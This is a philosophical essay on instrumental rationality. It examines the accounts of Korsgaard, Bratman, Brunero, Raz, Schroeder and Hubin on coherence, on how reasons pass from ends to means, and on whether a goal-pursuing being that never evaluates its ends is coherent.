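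In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), Bratman argues that people normally have a reason to be coherent on each particular occasion, because they have a reason to govern their own lives. To govern herself, a person needs to have a place where she stands, an idea Bratman takes from Harry Frankfurt. If Joan is set on keeping her tooth but not on doing what she knows it takes, there is no fact about where she stands on the tooth. Her incoherence is therefore already a failure to govern herself, and not merely a threat to her self-governance in the long run, as in Korsgaard's argument about the person who is always derailed.

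This account relies on the value of self-governance, but not on the value of the particular end or on what the agent thinks of that end. The ruler can regain a settled position on what to do by resigning or by planning the murder, and the two seem equally good for self-governance, though he has other reasons to prefer resigning. So Bratman's account supports neither the endorsement reading nor the worth reading.

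Bratman does come closer to the required-ends reading. If he is right, the instrumental principle has authority because there is something else that people have reason to care about, and a strict instrumentalist can't say that. In a note to *Rational Planning Agency*, he describes one of its arguments as an argument for rational pressure towards a certain end, presumably self-governance, given the capacities for planning and for governing oneself over time. Korsgaard could fairly say that this is the sort of thing she had in mind. But such an end is much less demanding than morality, and it is compatible with running a long and well-organized tyranny.

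Brunero's *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance* objects that Bratman's account produces both too few reasons and too many. It produces too few because some incoherent people have a place where they stand. Joan, for example, might be wholehearted about her tooth, never waver, and still not decide to go. It produces too many because ambivalent people may also lack a place where they stand, and there needn't be anything wrong with them. Brunero describes Sally, who is torn between a fulfilling career in philosophy and a dull job in Silicon Valley that would let her give a lot of money to charity. Frankfurt regards ambivalence as a disease of the will, but Brunero thinks Sally is responding to good reasons on both sides, and that seems right.

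Another problem arises if the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either his ambition or his belief. He can then become coherent only by intending the murder, so a reason to be coherent might seem to give him a reason to intend it. Bratman replies that someone who can't revise an end isn't capable of governing himself in that area, so he no longer has that reason to be coherent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Bratman concedes that the ruler is still violating the rational requirement. So on Bratman's view, a person can be incoherent without having any reason not to be.

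### Attitudes that can't all succeed

Brunero's own explanation is that when someone violates the principle, at least one of her attitudes is bound to fail. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person does what she intends. Joan intends to keep her tooth and believes she will keep it only if she intends to see the dentist, but she doesn't intend to see the dentist. Her intention to keep the tooth can then succeed only if her belief is false. This explanation doesn't rely on self-governance or on any thesis about which beliefs intending involves.

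This seems the simplest of the three accounts, and it doesn't presuppose that ends are valued, since someone can think her end worthless and still have an intention that succeeds or fails. It also explains why wanting differs from intending, at least if desires don't fail merely because people never act on them. It avoids the problem about the word "possible" because it requires only that Joan *won't* keep the tooth. Samuel Fullhart, Camilo Martinez and Julian Fink have since used the same idea to explain incoherence in general.

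The view that irrationality consists in guaranteed failure faces counterexamples as a general theory. Someone who writes a long book may believe every claim in it but say in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she seems modest rather than irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip also mention people who believe that they ought to do something and don't intend to do it. Their belief can be true, so it is hard to see which of their attitudes is bound to fail. Brunero's explanation of Joan's case may survive, since guaranteed failure could be the fault there without being the fault in every case. But the preface case shows that guaranteed failure isn't always enough for irrationality, so Brunero still needs to explain why it is enough in Joan's case.

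Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord propose a related account in which reasons take the place of success. On their view, people are incoherent when there is no situation in which their reasons would support all their attitudes. The ruler shouldn't intend to stay in power on these terms, whereas Joan, whose tooth is worth keeping, should intend to see the dentist. The value of the end matters here, but the person's opinion of that value need not matter.

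The hard cases for this view involve optional ends. Suppose your reasons permit a trip to the supermarket but don't require it, and you can get there only by bicycle. You are permitted to intend to go, you have good evidence that you need the bicycle, and you are permitted not to intend to ride it. Each attitude is acceptable alone, but the combination is incoherent. Kiesewetter answers that maintaining an intention you won't carry out wastes resources. This is often true, but the waste may be tiny, and the combination seems just as incoherent when it is.

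In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan gives values an even larger role and thinks philosophers should stop treating instrumental coherence as a basic requirement. Sylvan would explain the order in people's practical thinking by what they value and how they value it. For example, if I respect your privacy, I decide to knock before entering your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy consists of in that situation, rather than a means of producing respect. This describes much practical thought well, and it may show that philosophers use the word "means" too loosely. It is less helpful with the book-burner, who finds nothing to respect or promote in burning the cookbooks but still seems incoherent as she stands by the fire.

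### Whether coherence is worth having

Each of these accounts identifies something wrong with Joan's combination of attitudes, but that does not settle whether she has any reason to avoid it.

Niko Kolodny asks what reason we have to keep our intentions and beliefs coherent. Such a reason would have to apply to both at once, but reasons for belief are evidence of what is true, whereas reasons for intending something are usually about what would be good to do. Coherence might instead be good in itself, but Kolodny calls this "psychic tidiness" and, as Brunero reports, finds it "outlandish" to list it alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Raz agrees that Joan may have no reason to be coherent on a given occasion, though he thinks her incoherence shows that she isn't functioning well as an agent.

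Kolodny then has to explain why it *seems* that an incoherent person should do something about her incoherence. He suggests that when we call people irrational, we are pointing out what they are already committed to thinking. An incoherent person can tell that at least one of her attitudes needs to change, and if she thinks about it she will form a view about which. We then urge her to act on that view, which seems authoritative to her because it is her own.

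The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against Kolodny's explanation. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it, but she hasn't formed the intention to poison it. She knows that she should give up the whole plan. Instead she decides to poison the coffee. She has gone against her own view about which attitude to change, and she has done something terrible. Yet she no longer has the fault of intending an end without intending the means she believes necessary, and Kolodny's explanation seems to miss that fault.

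Worsnip tries to answer the sceptics without claiming that coherence is itself good. On his view, the fact that a combination of attitudes is incoherent is a reason to treat it as off-limits when deciding what to do. Joan can consider going to the dentist and keeping her tooth, or staying at home and giving up on keeping it. She shouldn't treat intending to keep the tooth without intending to go as a third option and weigh its advantages. Because this is a reason about how to deliberate, it doesn't have to be weighed against her evidence about whether she needs the dentist or her reasons for keeping the tooth.

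That seems a fair description of what sensible people do. But Kolodny can ask why Joan should deliberate in this way, and Worsnip's answer is that it is simply fitting to do so. Some philosophers will think this answer needs further explanation. It also doesn't cover people who aren't deliberating. If Joan became incoherent while thinking about something else, a reason to exclude the incoherence from her deliberations isn't obviously a reason to resolve it. Kiesewetter has criticized Worsnip's defence, and in their joint survey of these debates the two find deep problems for every available view.

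*Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) suggests that coherence may have no normative significance on its own, but that it does have some as part of a larger whole that includes responding to evidence. Most of the debate has assumed that if coherence matters, one must be able to say what is good about it alone. That assumption may well be wrong, since writers have reason to punctuate even though punctuation has no value apart from sentences.

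Korsgaard would agree with this proposal that the instrumental principle can't stand by itself. But the accounts based on beliefs and joint success count against her required-ends reading, because they identify a fault in Joan without appealing to any principle about which ends to adopt. Korsgaard's best response is that not every fault is a normative fault. A ransom note with a spelling mistake is faulty, but the kidnapper has no reason to correct it. If Joan's incoherence is like that, something else must give her a reason to care about it, and neither Wallace's explanation nor Brunero's supplies one.

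Even then, coherence wouldn't have to get its authority from her opinion of the tooth. Bratman would say that it comes from the value of running her own life, and Worsnip that no further value is needed. One ruler might be proud of his reign, while another is ashamed of his and clings to power anyway. If coherence got its authority from people's approval of their ends, the proud ruler would have a reason to put his intentions in order that the ashamed one lacked. It is hard to see why he would. If anything, the ashamed ruler is more likely to make his intentions coherent by giving up power.

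## Whether reasons for means must come from reasons for ends

Even if coherence matters, the ruler who can keep power only by murder doesn't seem to have a good reason to kill. On the worth reading, the means are called for only if the end really is worth pursuing. This reading explains his incoherence poorly, but it may be right about what he has *reason* to do.

### How a reason reaches the means

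Suppose Joan would chew badly without a certain tooth, so she has a reason to keep it. Because only the dentist can save it, she also has a reason to see the dentist. Philosophers call this passing of a reason from an end to its means "transmission".

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) calls his version the facilitative principle. If you have a reason to do something that no other reason defeats, you have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help you do it, but only one. If you have such a reason to be in Oxford, you have a reason to drive there, take the train, or beg a lift from a friend. The plan has to be feasible. You may have a reason to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today, but if the airlines are on strike, you have no reason to buy a ticket.

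The principle doesn't refer to the person's ends. Raz describes Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares about nothing but her career. She has a reason to feed the child whether or not she has made feeding the child one of her ends, and Raz thinks it would make no sense to say she has no reason to buy the child's food.

Transmission and the instrumental principle therefore apply in different cases. If Joan's tooth is useful but she doesn't care about it, she has a reason to see the dentist, but she doesn't violate the instrumental principle by staying at home. If the tooth is useless but she intends to keep it, she violates the principle by staying at home on the last day, even though the tooth gives her no reason to go.

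Raz thinks that having an end can make a difference to a person's reasons. For someone who means to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the 20th matters a great deal, while for anyone else it is just a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. But he thinks a goal can add to someone's reasons in this way only if it was worth adopting, and he notes that this brings him close to Korsgaard. This view also explains how optional ends can matter. Nobody has to collect stamps, but collectors have a reason others lack to buy a rare one.

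Stating exactly when reasons pass to means is harder than Joan's case suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several problems, most of them about means that are sufficient but not necessary for the end. Suppose you have a reason to stop feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating a sandwich would achieve that, but John Broome pointed out that killing yourself would too. Or suppose Kenny has a reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display. He therefore has a reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf is one way to do that, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake.

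Ryan Millsap has shown that repeated steps can produce a reason for anything. Suppose you have a reason to answer a letter. To answer it, you must do at least one of two things, answer it or set fire to the curtains. Setting fire to the curtains is sufficient for doing at least one of them. So if reasons pass both to necessary means and to sufficient ones, your reason to answer the letter gives you a reason to set fire to the curtains. Raz would reject the first step, because he denies that a reason to do one thing is automatically a reason to do that thing or some other.

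Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020) conclude in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?* that there are good reasons to reject the liberal view, on which an action inherits a reason whenever it is a means to something the person has non-instrumental reason to do. That seems right, but it leaves room for stricter principles, such as the principle that if you ought to achieve an end, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. If the only way to improve college policy is to murder an old don who vetoes every change, this principle doesn't imply that you ought to murder him, because we can say instead that you ought not to improve the policy.

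### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known objection to the stricter principle comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to review it, which requires accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review, and the editor will presumably wait a long time for nothing. So it seems that he ought to decline. If so, he ought to achieve an end, but it isn't true that he ought to take the necessary means to it.

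Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the principle by drawing out a consequence of Jackson and Pargetter's view. They hold that Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation and write the review, and also that he ought to decline. He can't do both, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument, they must give up the idea that if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it is possible to do both. That idea would be hard to give up, because people ask what they ought to do in order to do it, and Procrastinate couldn't follow their answer however hard he tried.

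Kiesewetter's argument is more convincing if we can explain why declining looks right. "Given that you won't write it, you ought to decline" may well be true, but it doesn't follow that Procrastinate ought to decline. Similarly, a man who is going to drive home drunk ought at least to drive slowly, but it doesn't follow that he ought to drive. Some readers will feel that Procrastinate can't help himself. In that case, it is doubtful that he ought to review the book, and without that "ought" there is none to pass to the means.

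This defence is about what Procrastinate ought to do and leaves open how strong his reason to accept is. Professor Dispatch, who is in the same position but nearly always delivers, may well have more reason to accept than Procrastinate has. Kiesewetter's point about doing both doesn't rule this out, since reasons, unlike "oughts", often favour actions that nobody could do together. If Joan tends to miss appointments she has booked, she may have less reason to book one than her more reliable neighbour has, even if both ought to.

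### Raz's "myth"

Raz thinks the facilitative principle covers much of what people mean by instrumental reasons. It doesn't cover the fault of someone who neglects the means to a worthless end, because such an end gives her no reason to take the means. Raz treats this fault as a malfunction in her capacity to respond to what she takes to be reasons, even if the result happens to be good.

Raz then argues that malfunctions of this kind aren't specific to means. A teacher who believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but doesn't, shows weakness in adopting an end. If he does care, and believes that teaching well requires detailed comments on his students' essays, but doesn't write any, he shows weakness in taking the means. Raz thinks the teacher falls short of the same standards in both cases. Similarly, chronic dithering can stop people from settling on ends as well as from pursuing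 them. Raz concludes that there is no separate kind of rationality about means and ends, and that philosophers who thought there was had created a myth.

Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, replies that this is a reason to widen the category of instrumental irrationality rather than abolish it. In a broad sense, the category could also include failing to take one's own advice about which ends to adopt. He thinks these failures are alike because none depends on whether the person's opinions about value are correct, much as an argument can be valid although its premises are false. Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, calls this reply playing with words.

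The label may not matter much, but Raz's examples don't establish his conclusion. Two failures can have the same cause and still violate different standards. Carelessness can make someone misspell a word or drive through a stop sign, but the rules of spelling are still distinct from the rules of the road. Weakness of will may cause both of the teacher's failures, but only the second leaves him with an intention that can't succeed unless one of his beliefs is false.

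Sobel also suggests that Raz could explain rationality in terms of value, as just trying one's best to follow the facilitative principle given what one believes to be worthwhile. Sobel calls this the principle's "subjective shadow". This account resembles the endorsement reading because both use the person's own opinion of the end to explain why neglecting the means is a fault.

Sobel sees the difficulty with this view. You think it is crazy to go to the party, but you decide to go anyway. If you are going, you should bring beer, and you forget. You seem to have made a practical mistake, although you weren't trying to achieve anything you considered worthwhile. The example could be better, since people can forget things without being irrational, and you can get into most parties without beer. But suppose you know the host turns away anyone who comes without beer. You are still set on going,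 and you walk past the last open shop without deciding to buy any. Your low opinion of the party doesn't seem to excuse you.

Raz would probably say that you still saw something good in the party. In his reply, he says that a person who guzzles chocolate against his better judgement eats it because he enjoys the taste, and so believes he has some reason to get it. That is plausible for chocolate and most parties, but it doesn't cover people like the book-burner, who see no reason at all for what they have decided to do.

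### Whether any end at all gives a reason

Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, thinks the claim that a worthless end gives no reason to take the means is much less obvious than it has seemed so far. The usual evidence for it comes from absurd or horrible ends. It sounds false that someone who wants to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn has a reason to seek security clearance, or that someone who wants to become the world's most prolific axe-murderer has a reason to practise his swing.

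Schroeder answers that "there is a reason to do it" sounds false whenever the reason is weak enough, even if the reason exists. People talk about reasons to decide what to do, so when someone mentions one, we assume it is worth considering. Schroeder's example is that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds mad. It sounds slightly less mad when he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less mad still when he explains that this is about as bad as reasons get and that you shouldn't give it any thought. Perhaps the axe-murderer's reason to practise also exists but is too weak to be worth considering.

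Raz can hardly reject this way of thinking, because he uses it himself. When Broome objects that the facilitative principle gives you a reason to kill yourself to avoid feeling hungry, Raz cites Schroeder's point and says that there may be such a reason. Schroeder then uses the principle against Raz. If functioning properly as an agent is good, there is presumably some reason to do it. An agent who is neglecting the means to his end could function properly again by taking them, so by the facilitative principle he has a reason to take them, whatever the end is.

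Raz replies that neglecting the means isn't always a malfunction. A smoker who intends to quit, and knows that the only way is to stop altogether, may reasonably spend time working up the nerve. This is true, but Schroeder's argument relies only on cases where the neglect is a malfunction. The case of the ruler on his last day of power seems to be one, and Raz, who regards rational agency as part of the value of persons, can't easily deny that there is some reason to exercise it well. He may have to accept that the ruler has a tiny reason to commit the murder.

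It doesn't follow that ends in general give reasons. The car example works because iron is good for you, so we can see what the weak reason would be. Schroeder points out that someone can hold that there is a reason to count grass without saying what it is. But Raz doubts that there is any reason in such a case. He says that, from a sick person's point of view, the reason to take medicine is that the illness threatens her health, not that curing it is her goal. Her having that goal is just another fact about the world. Raz doesn't see why his intending to go north should give him a reason to go there if a tree's leaning north doesn't.

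Schroeder also argues from an analogy with evidence. If you see Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt, you have a reason to believe that he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, your reason is weaker. If there is a third identical brother, it is weaker still, so the twin can't have removed it completely. Schroeder suggests that even when a reason seems to vanish, as when a film director then shouts "Cut!", a vanishingly weak one remains. Similarly, an immoral end might still give you a reason to take the means, but one with almost no weight. Raz finds it implausible that nothing can cancel a reason, and gives the example of being released from a promise. His view seems better. If I promised to return your ladder tonight and you have released me from that promise, I don't still have a very faint obligation to return it tonight.

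Schroeder isn't committed to the view that intentions give us reasons. He says he doesn't really know what to think about ends understood as things we intend, and that the interesting question is about desires.

### Nothing to pass on

Transmission by itself doesn't create any reasons, just as a law of inheritance doesn't make anyone rich if nobody has ever earned anything. This makes trouble for strict instrumentalists. If they want to say that people have *reasons* to take the means, they face the following argument:

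1. The only truth about reasons for action is that they pass from ends to means.
2. A reason can pass from an end to the means only if there is a reason for the end.
3. There might be a reason for one end because it serves another, but this has to stop at ends that people pursue for their own sake.
4. Nothing gives anyone a reason for those ends.
5. So nobody has a reason to take the means to anything.

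Suppose Joan sees the dentist to keep a tooth, keeps the tooth to eat well, and eats well because she enjoys it. If there is no reason to want enjoyment, then this chain gives her no reason to keep the tooth or see the dentist.

Hubin sets out a version of this puzzle and thinks it is the real basis of Korsgaard's complaint. The puzzle works against the strict view if what calls for the means is understood in terms of worth. But it leaves open what supplies the missing starting point, which might be friendship and knowledge, the moral law, or the mere fact that people want things.

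### Wanting as the source

Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories, on which practical reasons come from what people want, with value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. Both kinds of theory can accept transmission. On a desire-based theory, Joan's wanting to keep her tooth is enough to give her a reason to see the dentist. She needn't think that keeping it is good, and keeping it needn't be good apart from her wanting to.

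This is the best answer to the nothing-to-pass-on argument. It rejects the first and fourth steps and relies on nothing more mysterious than wanting. Raz's arguments don't refute it, since he denies that having an *end* gives a reason, and his own account of reasons assumes that they come from value. Sobel defends the view that all of a person's reasons rest on what she contingently cares about, and points out that this is a rival account of what is valuable for people, not an attempt to do without value.

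A common objection is that desires don't themselves provide reasons. If Joan wants to keep her tooth because it helps her chew, then its helping her chew is the reason to keep it. Her desire passes this reason along without adding to it. Tanyi (2010), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, examines Sobel's counterexample that people simply like or dislike some experiences. I have no reason for liking the taste of liquorice, but my liking it seems to give me a reason to eat some. The example supports the desire-based theorist but isn't decisive, because a value-based theorist can say that the pleasure is the reason. It also doesn't show that every desire provides a reason in the way a liking seems to.

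Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. Quinn couldn't see how this bare disposition gives the man any reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees, but denies that a bare disposition is a desire in the relevant sense. People are also disposed to fall asleep in department meetings and to become tongue-tied around celebrities, and nobody supposes that they value doing so. Hubin's own theory starts from what people value for its own sake. He suspects that Quinn would remain unsatisfied whatever was added to the disposition. If the man also felt pleased when radios were on and sorry about the ones he had missed, one could still ask why this gives him a reason to turn them on.

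Hubin answers that this question is based on a mistake, which he explains with an example from the philosophy of law. A parking regulation is legally valid because a council had the power to make it, and some more basic law gave the council that power. Eventually this chain reaches a most basic rule. Hans Kelsen thought that this rule had to be valid too, or it couldn't make anything else valid. Since nothing further could make it valid, he said that lawyers presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart replied that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. People in the society accept it, and to be valid is just to meet the tests it lays down. Asking whether the basic rule itself is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long.

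Similarly, Hubin thinks that what a person ultimately values is a brute fact about her, neither rationally advisable nor inadvisable. An action's being rationally advisable for her consists in its standing in the right relation to that fact. He therefore also rejects the second step of the argument. Ends can make means advisable even though nothing makes the ends advisable, which is why he calls the normativity of instrumental rationality "groundless".

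### Whether this is the principle Korsgaard demands

For the desire-based theorist, the instrumental principle depends on another principle, "People have reason to get what they want", which isn't about means. Hubin accepts this, though it may seem to concede Korsgaard's point.

But Korsgaard asks for principles that direct people to adopt certain ends, and this one doesn't. It only determines what Joan has reason to do, given what she already wants. Joan doesn't have to accept the principle either. If it is true, she has a reason to see the dentist even if she has never thought about where reasons come from, or thinks they come from God.

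Korsgaard could raise a different objection, based on Hubin's comparison with law. Someone can recognize that he has a legal reason to do something and, as Hubin says, correctly regard it as completely unimportant in deciding what to do. If rational advisability is like legal validity, Joan can agree that going to the dentist is advisable for her and still ask whether to go. Hubin replies that the standard is built from her own values, so it isn't foreign to her as a law may be. That gives her an interest in it. But he also says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against their reasons in this sense, and that his theory doesn't provide anyone with unqualified guidance on what to do.

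Hubin therefore avoids needing a further principle by claiming less for reasons than Korsgaard does. His position seems consistent, and it is enough to show that a theory of reasons can begin with something for which there is no reason. Value-based theories also need a starting point. Raz, for example, assumes that the value of a concert is a reason to listen to it, without deriving this from anything else. But a desire-based theorist who holds that Joan's reason settles what she should do, and not only what is advisable from her standpoint, needs to explain why her wants have that authority, and Hubin's account of validity doesn't explain this.

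### Which view is more modest

Instrumentalists often present their position as the cautious one. Nearly everyone agrees that people should take the means to their ends, so the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to add requirements about ends. Finlay describes opponents as replying that even the requirement to take the means involves a norm that binds people whatever they desire, and that once there is one such norm, there seems to be no principled reason to refuse others.

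*Practical Nihilism* finds the same strategy in Korsgaard, who places instrumentalism between nihilism, on which there are no practical reasons, and richer views that include prudence or morality. Any argument that takes someone from nihilism to instrumentalism is supposed to take her on to a richer view as well, and any objection an instrumentalist raises against the richer views is supposed to help the nihilist against the instrumentalist. For example, Hampton's point about fitting norms into a scientific picture of the world also applies to the instrumental principle.

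That example is convincing, but the strategy doesn't work for every argument. Someone might accept the instrumental principle because an intention without the necessary means is bound to fail unless one of the person's beliefs is false. This is a reason to reject nihilism, at least about coherence, but it has no counterpart for ends, because an intention to count blades of grass can succeed.

An instrumentalist who stops there holds a modest view, but it doesn't imply that anyone has reason to do anything. If she adds that people have reasons to take the means to their ends, she needs a source for those reasons. If that source is desire, she is claiming both that desires give reasons and that nothing else does, and the second claim is not modest. Raz describes Annabel, who feeds her child when its crying disturbs her or when she fears prosecution. A value-based theorist has to explain why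 the child's hunger gives Annabel a reason to feed it, which may be difficult. A desire-based theorist has to say that Annabel would have no reason to buy the child food if it were quiet, she didn't fear prosecution, and no other desire of hers were at stake.

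## Whether a being that only pursues goals is coherent

Annabel cares only about her career, but she presumably thinks a career is worth having. Suppose that Milo, by contrast, has goals but has never asked whether they are worth pursuing and has no opinion on the matter. When he wants honey, he works out where the bees are nesting, plaits a rope and climbs down to the nest. If the rope is too short, he makes it longer. He almost always takes the means he knows he needs.

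Milo differs from the book-burner, who acted against her own view of her end when she burned her roommate's books despite seeing no reason to. Milo has no view of his end, so his actions can't conflict with one.

Someone who asks whether such a being is coherent might be asking any of four things:

- Could Milo exist?
- Does he will his ends, as Joan wills to keep her tooth, or do his desires just move him?
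- Could he be irrational by his own lights?
- Does he have reasons to do what he does?

Korsgaard argues that willing an end means treating it as something there is reason to pursue. Her argument bears on whether Milo wills, can be irrational or has reasons, but not on whether he could exist. An argument about what willing involves can't rule out a creature that gets what it wants without willing anything.

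### Wantons and other animals

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes an agent called a wanton, who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act. A person does care, because he has "second-order volitions", which are desires that a particular desire move him to act.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug. When he takes it anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not really his own. The other may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, perhaps because of conditioning, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. He therefore can't win or lose the struggle, although whatever he does will frustrate one of the desires.

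Frankfurt says a wanton "may possess and employ rational faculties of a high order", and the second addict might plan very carefully how to get the drug. Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons, and thinks some adults may be too. If he is right, beings much like Milo are common.

Milo may not be a wanton, though. Suppose his fondness for afternoon naps keeps him from getting honey. He might want his desire for honey to be the one he acts on, for the same reason that he wants a longer rope. That would be a second-order volition, and it would make him a person by Frankfurt's definition, although he still hasn't asked whether honey is worth having. Frankfurt also says that the rational wanton is unconcerned with "the desirability of his desires themselves", as if this were the same as not caring which desire he acts on. But Milo could care which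 desire he acts on without ever considering whether it is a good one to have.

Korsgaard's account of animals is a closer match. In *Interacting with Animals* (2011), she suggests that instincts work like a lens. A hungry animal sees something as appetizing, and a frightened one sees something as threatening, without having to know that it is hungry or frightened. Korsgaard distinguishes intelligence from reason. Intelligence is the ability to learn what causes what and to use that knowledge to pursue one's ends, and animals that solve problems have it. Reason is the ability to consider what is moving one to believe or act, and to ask whether it justifies the belief or action. When a frightened animal runs, we can call its fear its reason by analogy with our own case, but the animal can't ask whether it should run. Korsgaard says that only human beings can do that, as far as anyone knows,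 but she treats this as an empirical question.

Milo is certainly intelligent, and he must know quite a lot about himself to plan around his naps. Korsgaard thinks that a being who is aware of what is influencing him is in a position to ask whether it should. But Milo might not ask. Frankfurt says that a wanton may lack the capacity for reflection or may just be indifferent to evaluating his own desires. Ordinary people are sometimes a little like this. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* remarks that most of us escape Hamlet's fate by breaking off our reflections and acting when circumstances press hard enough. Perhaps someone could go through life without ever starting to reflect on his ends. That might be difficult for anyone who has a language and lives among people who ask him questions, but this is a doubt about psychology, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't support it.

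### Whether Milo wills his ends

For Frankfurt, a person's will is just the desire that moves him all the way to action, or would if he acted. Milo has a will in that sense, and so does every wanton.

In her lecture, Korsgaard has a stricter view, on which every willed action involves both an incentive, which presents some action as a possibility, and a principle on which the person acts. If Joan acts on a desire, she takes it to be a reason. If the desire directly caused her to move, the result would be more like blushing or trembling. Animals also need something to play the role of a principle, and Korsgaard thinks their instincts do this, because instincts determine what an animal does with what it perceives and wants. Kohler (2021) explains that in *Self-Constitution* Korsgaard even treats this as a form of autonomy, since the animal acts on principles that belong to its own nature. So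 Korsgaard can accept that Milo acts.

It is less clear whether Korsgaard could accept that Milo wills as people do. She says that someone who acts on a desire has the principle of doing what he wants, and she might say this of Milo. But if he adopts that principle just by pursuing what he wants, then "taking a desire to be a reason" means very little, and the endorsement reading becomes nearly trivial. If adopting the principle requires him to consider his desires and approve of acting on them, he hasn't adopted it, so he wills nothing in Korsgaard's sense. The stricter requirement seems closer to what she intends. It means that Milo is no counterexample to her claim about willing, but also that the claim can't show there is anything wrong with him.

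Korsgaard might say instead that Milo is too scattered to be an agent at all, like someone who is always sidetracked. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* discusses her example of such a person from *Self-Constitution*, a student called Jeremy. He sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a title in a bookshop window and goes in, but before he finds the book he meets a friend, who invites him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having his beer, in too much pain to study.

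The critical notice argues that Jeremy never breaks the instrumental principle. His policy is to act on his strongest current desire, so he gives up each end as soon as he wants something else more. He lacks a lasting commitment to any ordinary end. But Korsgaard thinks the tyrant, who may pursue power single-mindedly, is even less unified than Jeremy. A just person could also have an evening like Jeremy's. If the book were a rare present for his father and he were in love with Neil, he might have a good reason for each change of course and still get nothing done.

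Whether Milo resembles Jeremy depends on how steady his desires are. If he has wanted honey all week and has kept working on the rope despite several temptations to stop, what he is after is clearly different from what tempts him. That steadiness may not amount to willing, but it makes him more than a collection of unrelated impulses.

### Whether Milo could fail by his own lights

Suppose Milo wants the honey and knows he must finish the rope before dark to get it, but for once he sits by the river instead. If his goal is just whatever moves him most, then his goal is now to sit by the river, and he hasn't failed at anything.

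But Milo may be able to make plans. If he decided this morning to get the honey and arranged his day around it, he can still have that plan while he sits there. He is then incoherent in the same way as Joan, because his plan can succeed only if he is wrong about needing the rope. This is true whatever he thinks of honey. Whether he can be irrational seems to depend on whether he has intentions, and nothing so far suggests that a being must evaluate its ends to have intentions.

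Korsgaard could object that this isn't a failure by Milo's own standards, because he doesn't hold himself to any. We can call a spider's web defective, but the spider isn't irrational for leaving a hole in it. According to Kohler, Korsgaard thinks that such standards are built into how an animal perceives the world, and that we can evaluate its movements against them even if the animal doesn't know they exist.

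At dusk, Milo may notice that he still means to get the honey but hasn't finished the rope, and get to work. He corrects himself by comparing what he is doing with what he planned, which the spider presumably can't do. The unfinished rope looks like a failure by his own standard, even if he never thinks he *ought* to have finished it. Joan didn't have to be thinking about what she ought to do when she stayed at home either, which counts against the view that irrationality means ignoring an "ought" that one accepts.

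### Whether Milo has reasons

On a value-based theory, Milo has a reason to fetch honey if he is hungry and it will feed him, whatever his opinions. On a desire-based theory, his wanting it may be enough. Hubin's version is harder to apply because it requires him to value honey, not just be disposed to pursue it. Milo has more than that disposition, since he pursues honey with some ingenuity and may be delighted to get it. He values honey if caring about it in this way is enough, but not if valuing it requires a judgement about its worth.

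Korsgaard would probably say that Milo has reasons only by analogy, as the frightened animal does. Things could still matter for him, because in her view things can be naturally good or bad for any creature that experiences the world and its own condition as attractive or aversive. She believes that the kind of good and bad that gives people reasons exists only because there are such creatures. If Milo enjoys food and suffers from hunger, then some of what he pursues is good for him, and others may have reason to help him get it. This clearly separates the endorsement reading from the worth reading, since a being can pursue things that are worth its pursuing without ever judging that they are.

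### Three desires and one day

So far Milo has had one main goal at a time, but today he has three strong desires. He wants to spend the day fishing for a pike, and we can give this desire a strength of 5. He also wants honey, with a strength of 3, and to mend his roof, with a strength of 4. He has time for both the honey and the roof, but fishing would leave no time for either.

His strongest desire is for the pike, but the honey and the roof together would satisfy more desire, 7 against 5. The instrumental principle doesn't require him to choose them, though many people would say for that reason that he ought to. If he intends to catch the pike, the principle requires him to take his rod to the river or give up the pike. If he intends to get the honey and mend the roof, it requires him to see to the rope and the thatch or give up those aims. He can comply fully with the principle whichever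 plan he chooses.

Korsgaard makes this point in her lecture on egoism, against people who think the instrumental principle already requires them to satisfy their desires as much as possible. She uses "maximum compossible set" for the combination of desired things that can be had together and would give the most satisfaction. A principle that requires people to pursue this set, and to prefer it to any particular thing they want, gives them an end, so it goes beyond requiring them to take the means to ends they already have.

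An egoist might answer that the set isn't a new end, because it contains only things Milo already wants. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that because each person's happiness is a good, the sum of everyone's happiness must be a good too. Unlike adding one acre of land to the next, maximizing happiness may require sacrificing someone's happiness, and that person can fairly ask what became of his part. Likewise, Milo's desire for the pike is counted in the calculation but not satisfied. Someone in his position can accept that 7 is more than 5 and still ask why the larger total should decide whether he gives up the pike. Discovering that he also desires the greatest total satisfaction wouldn't help, since that would be one more desire competing with the others.

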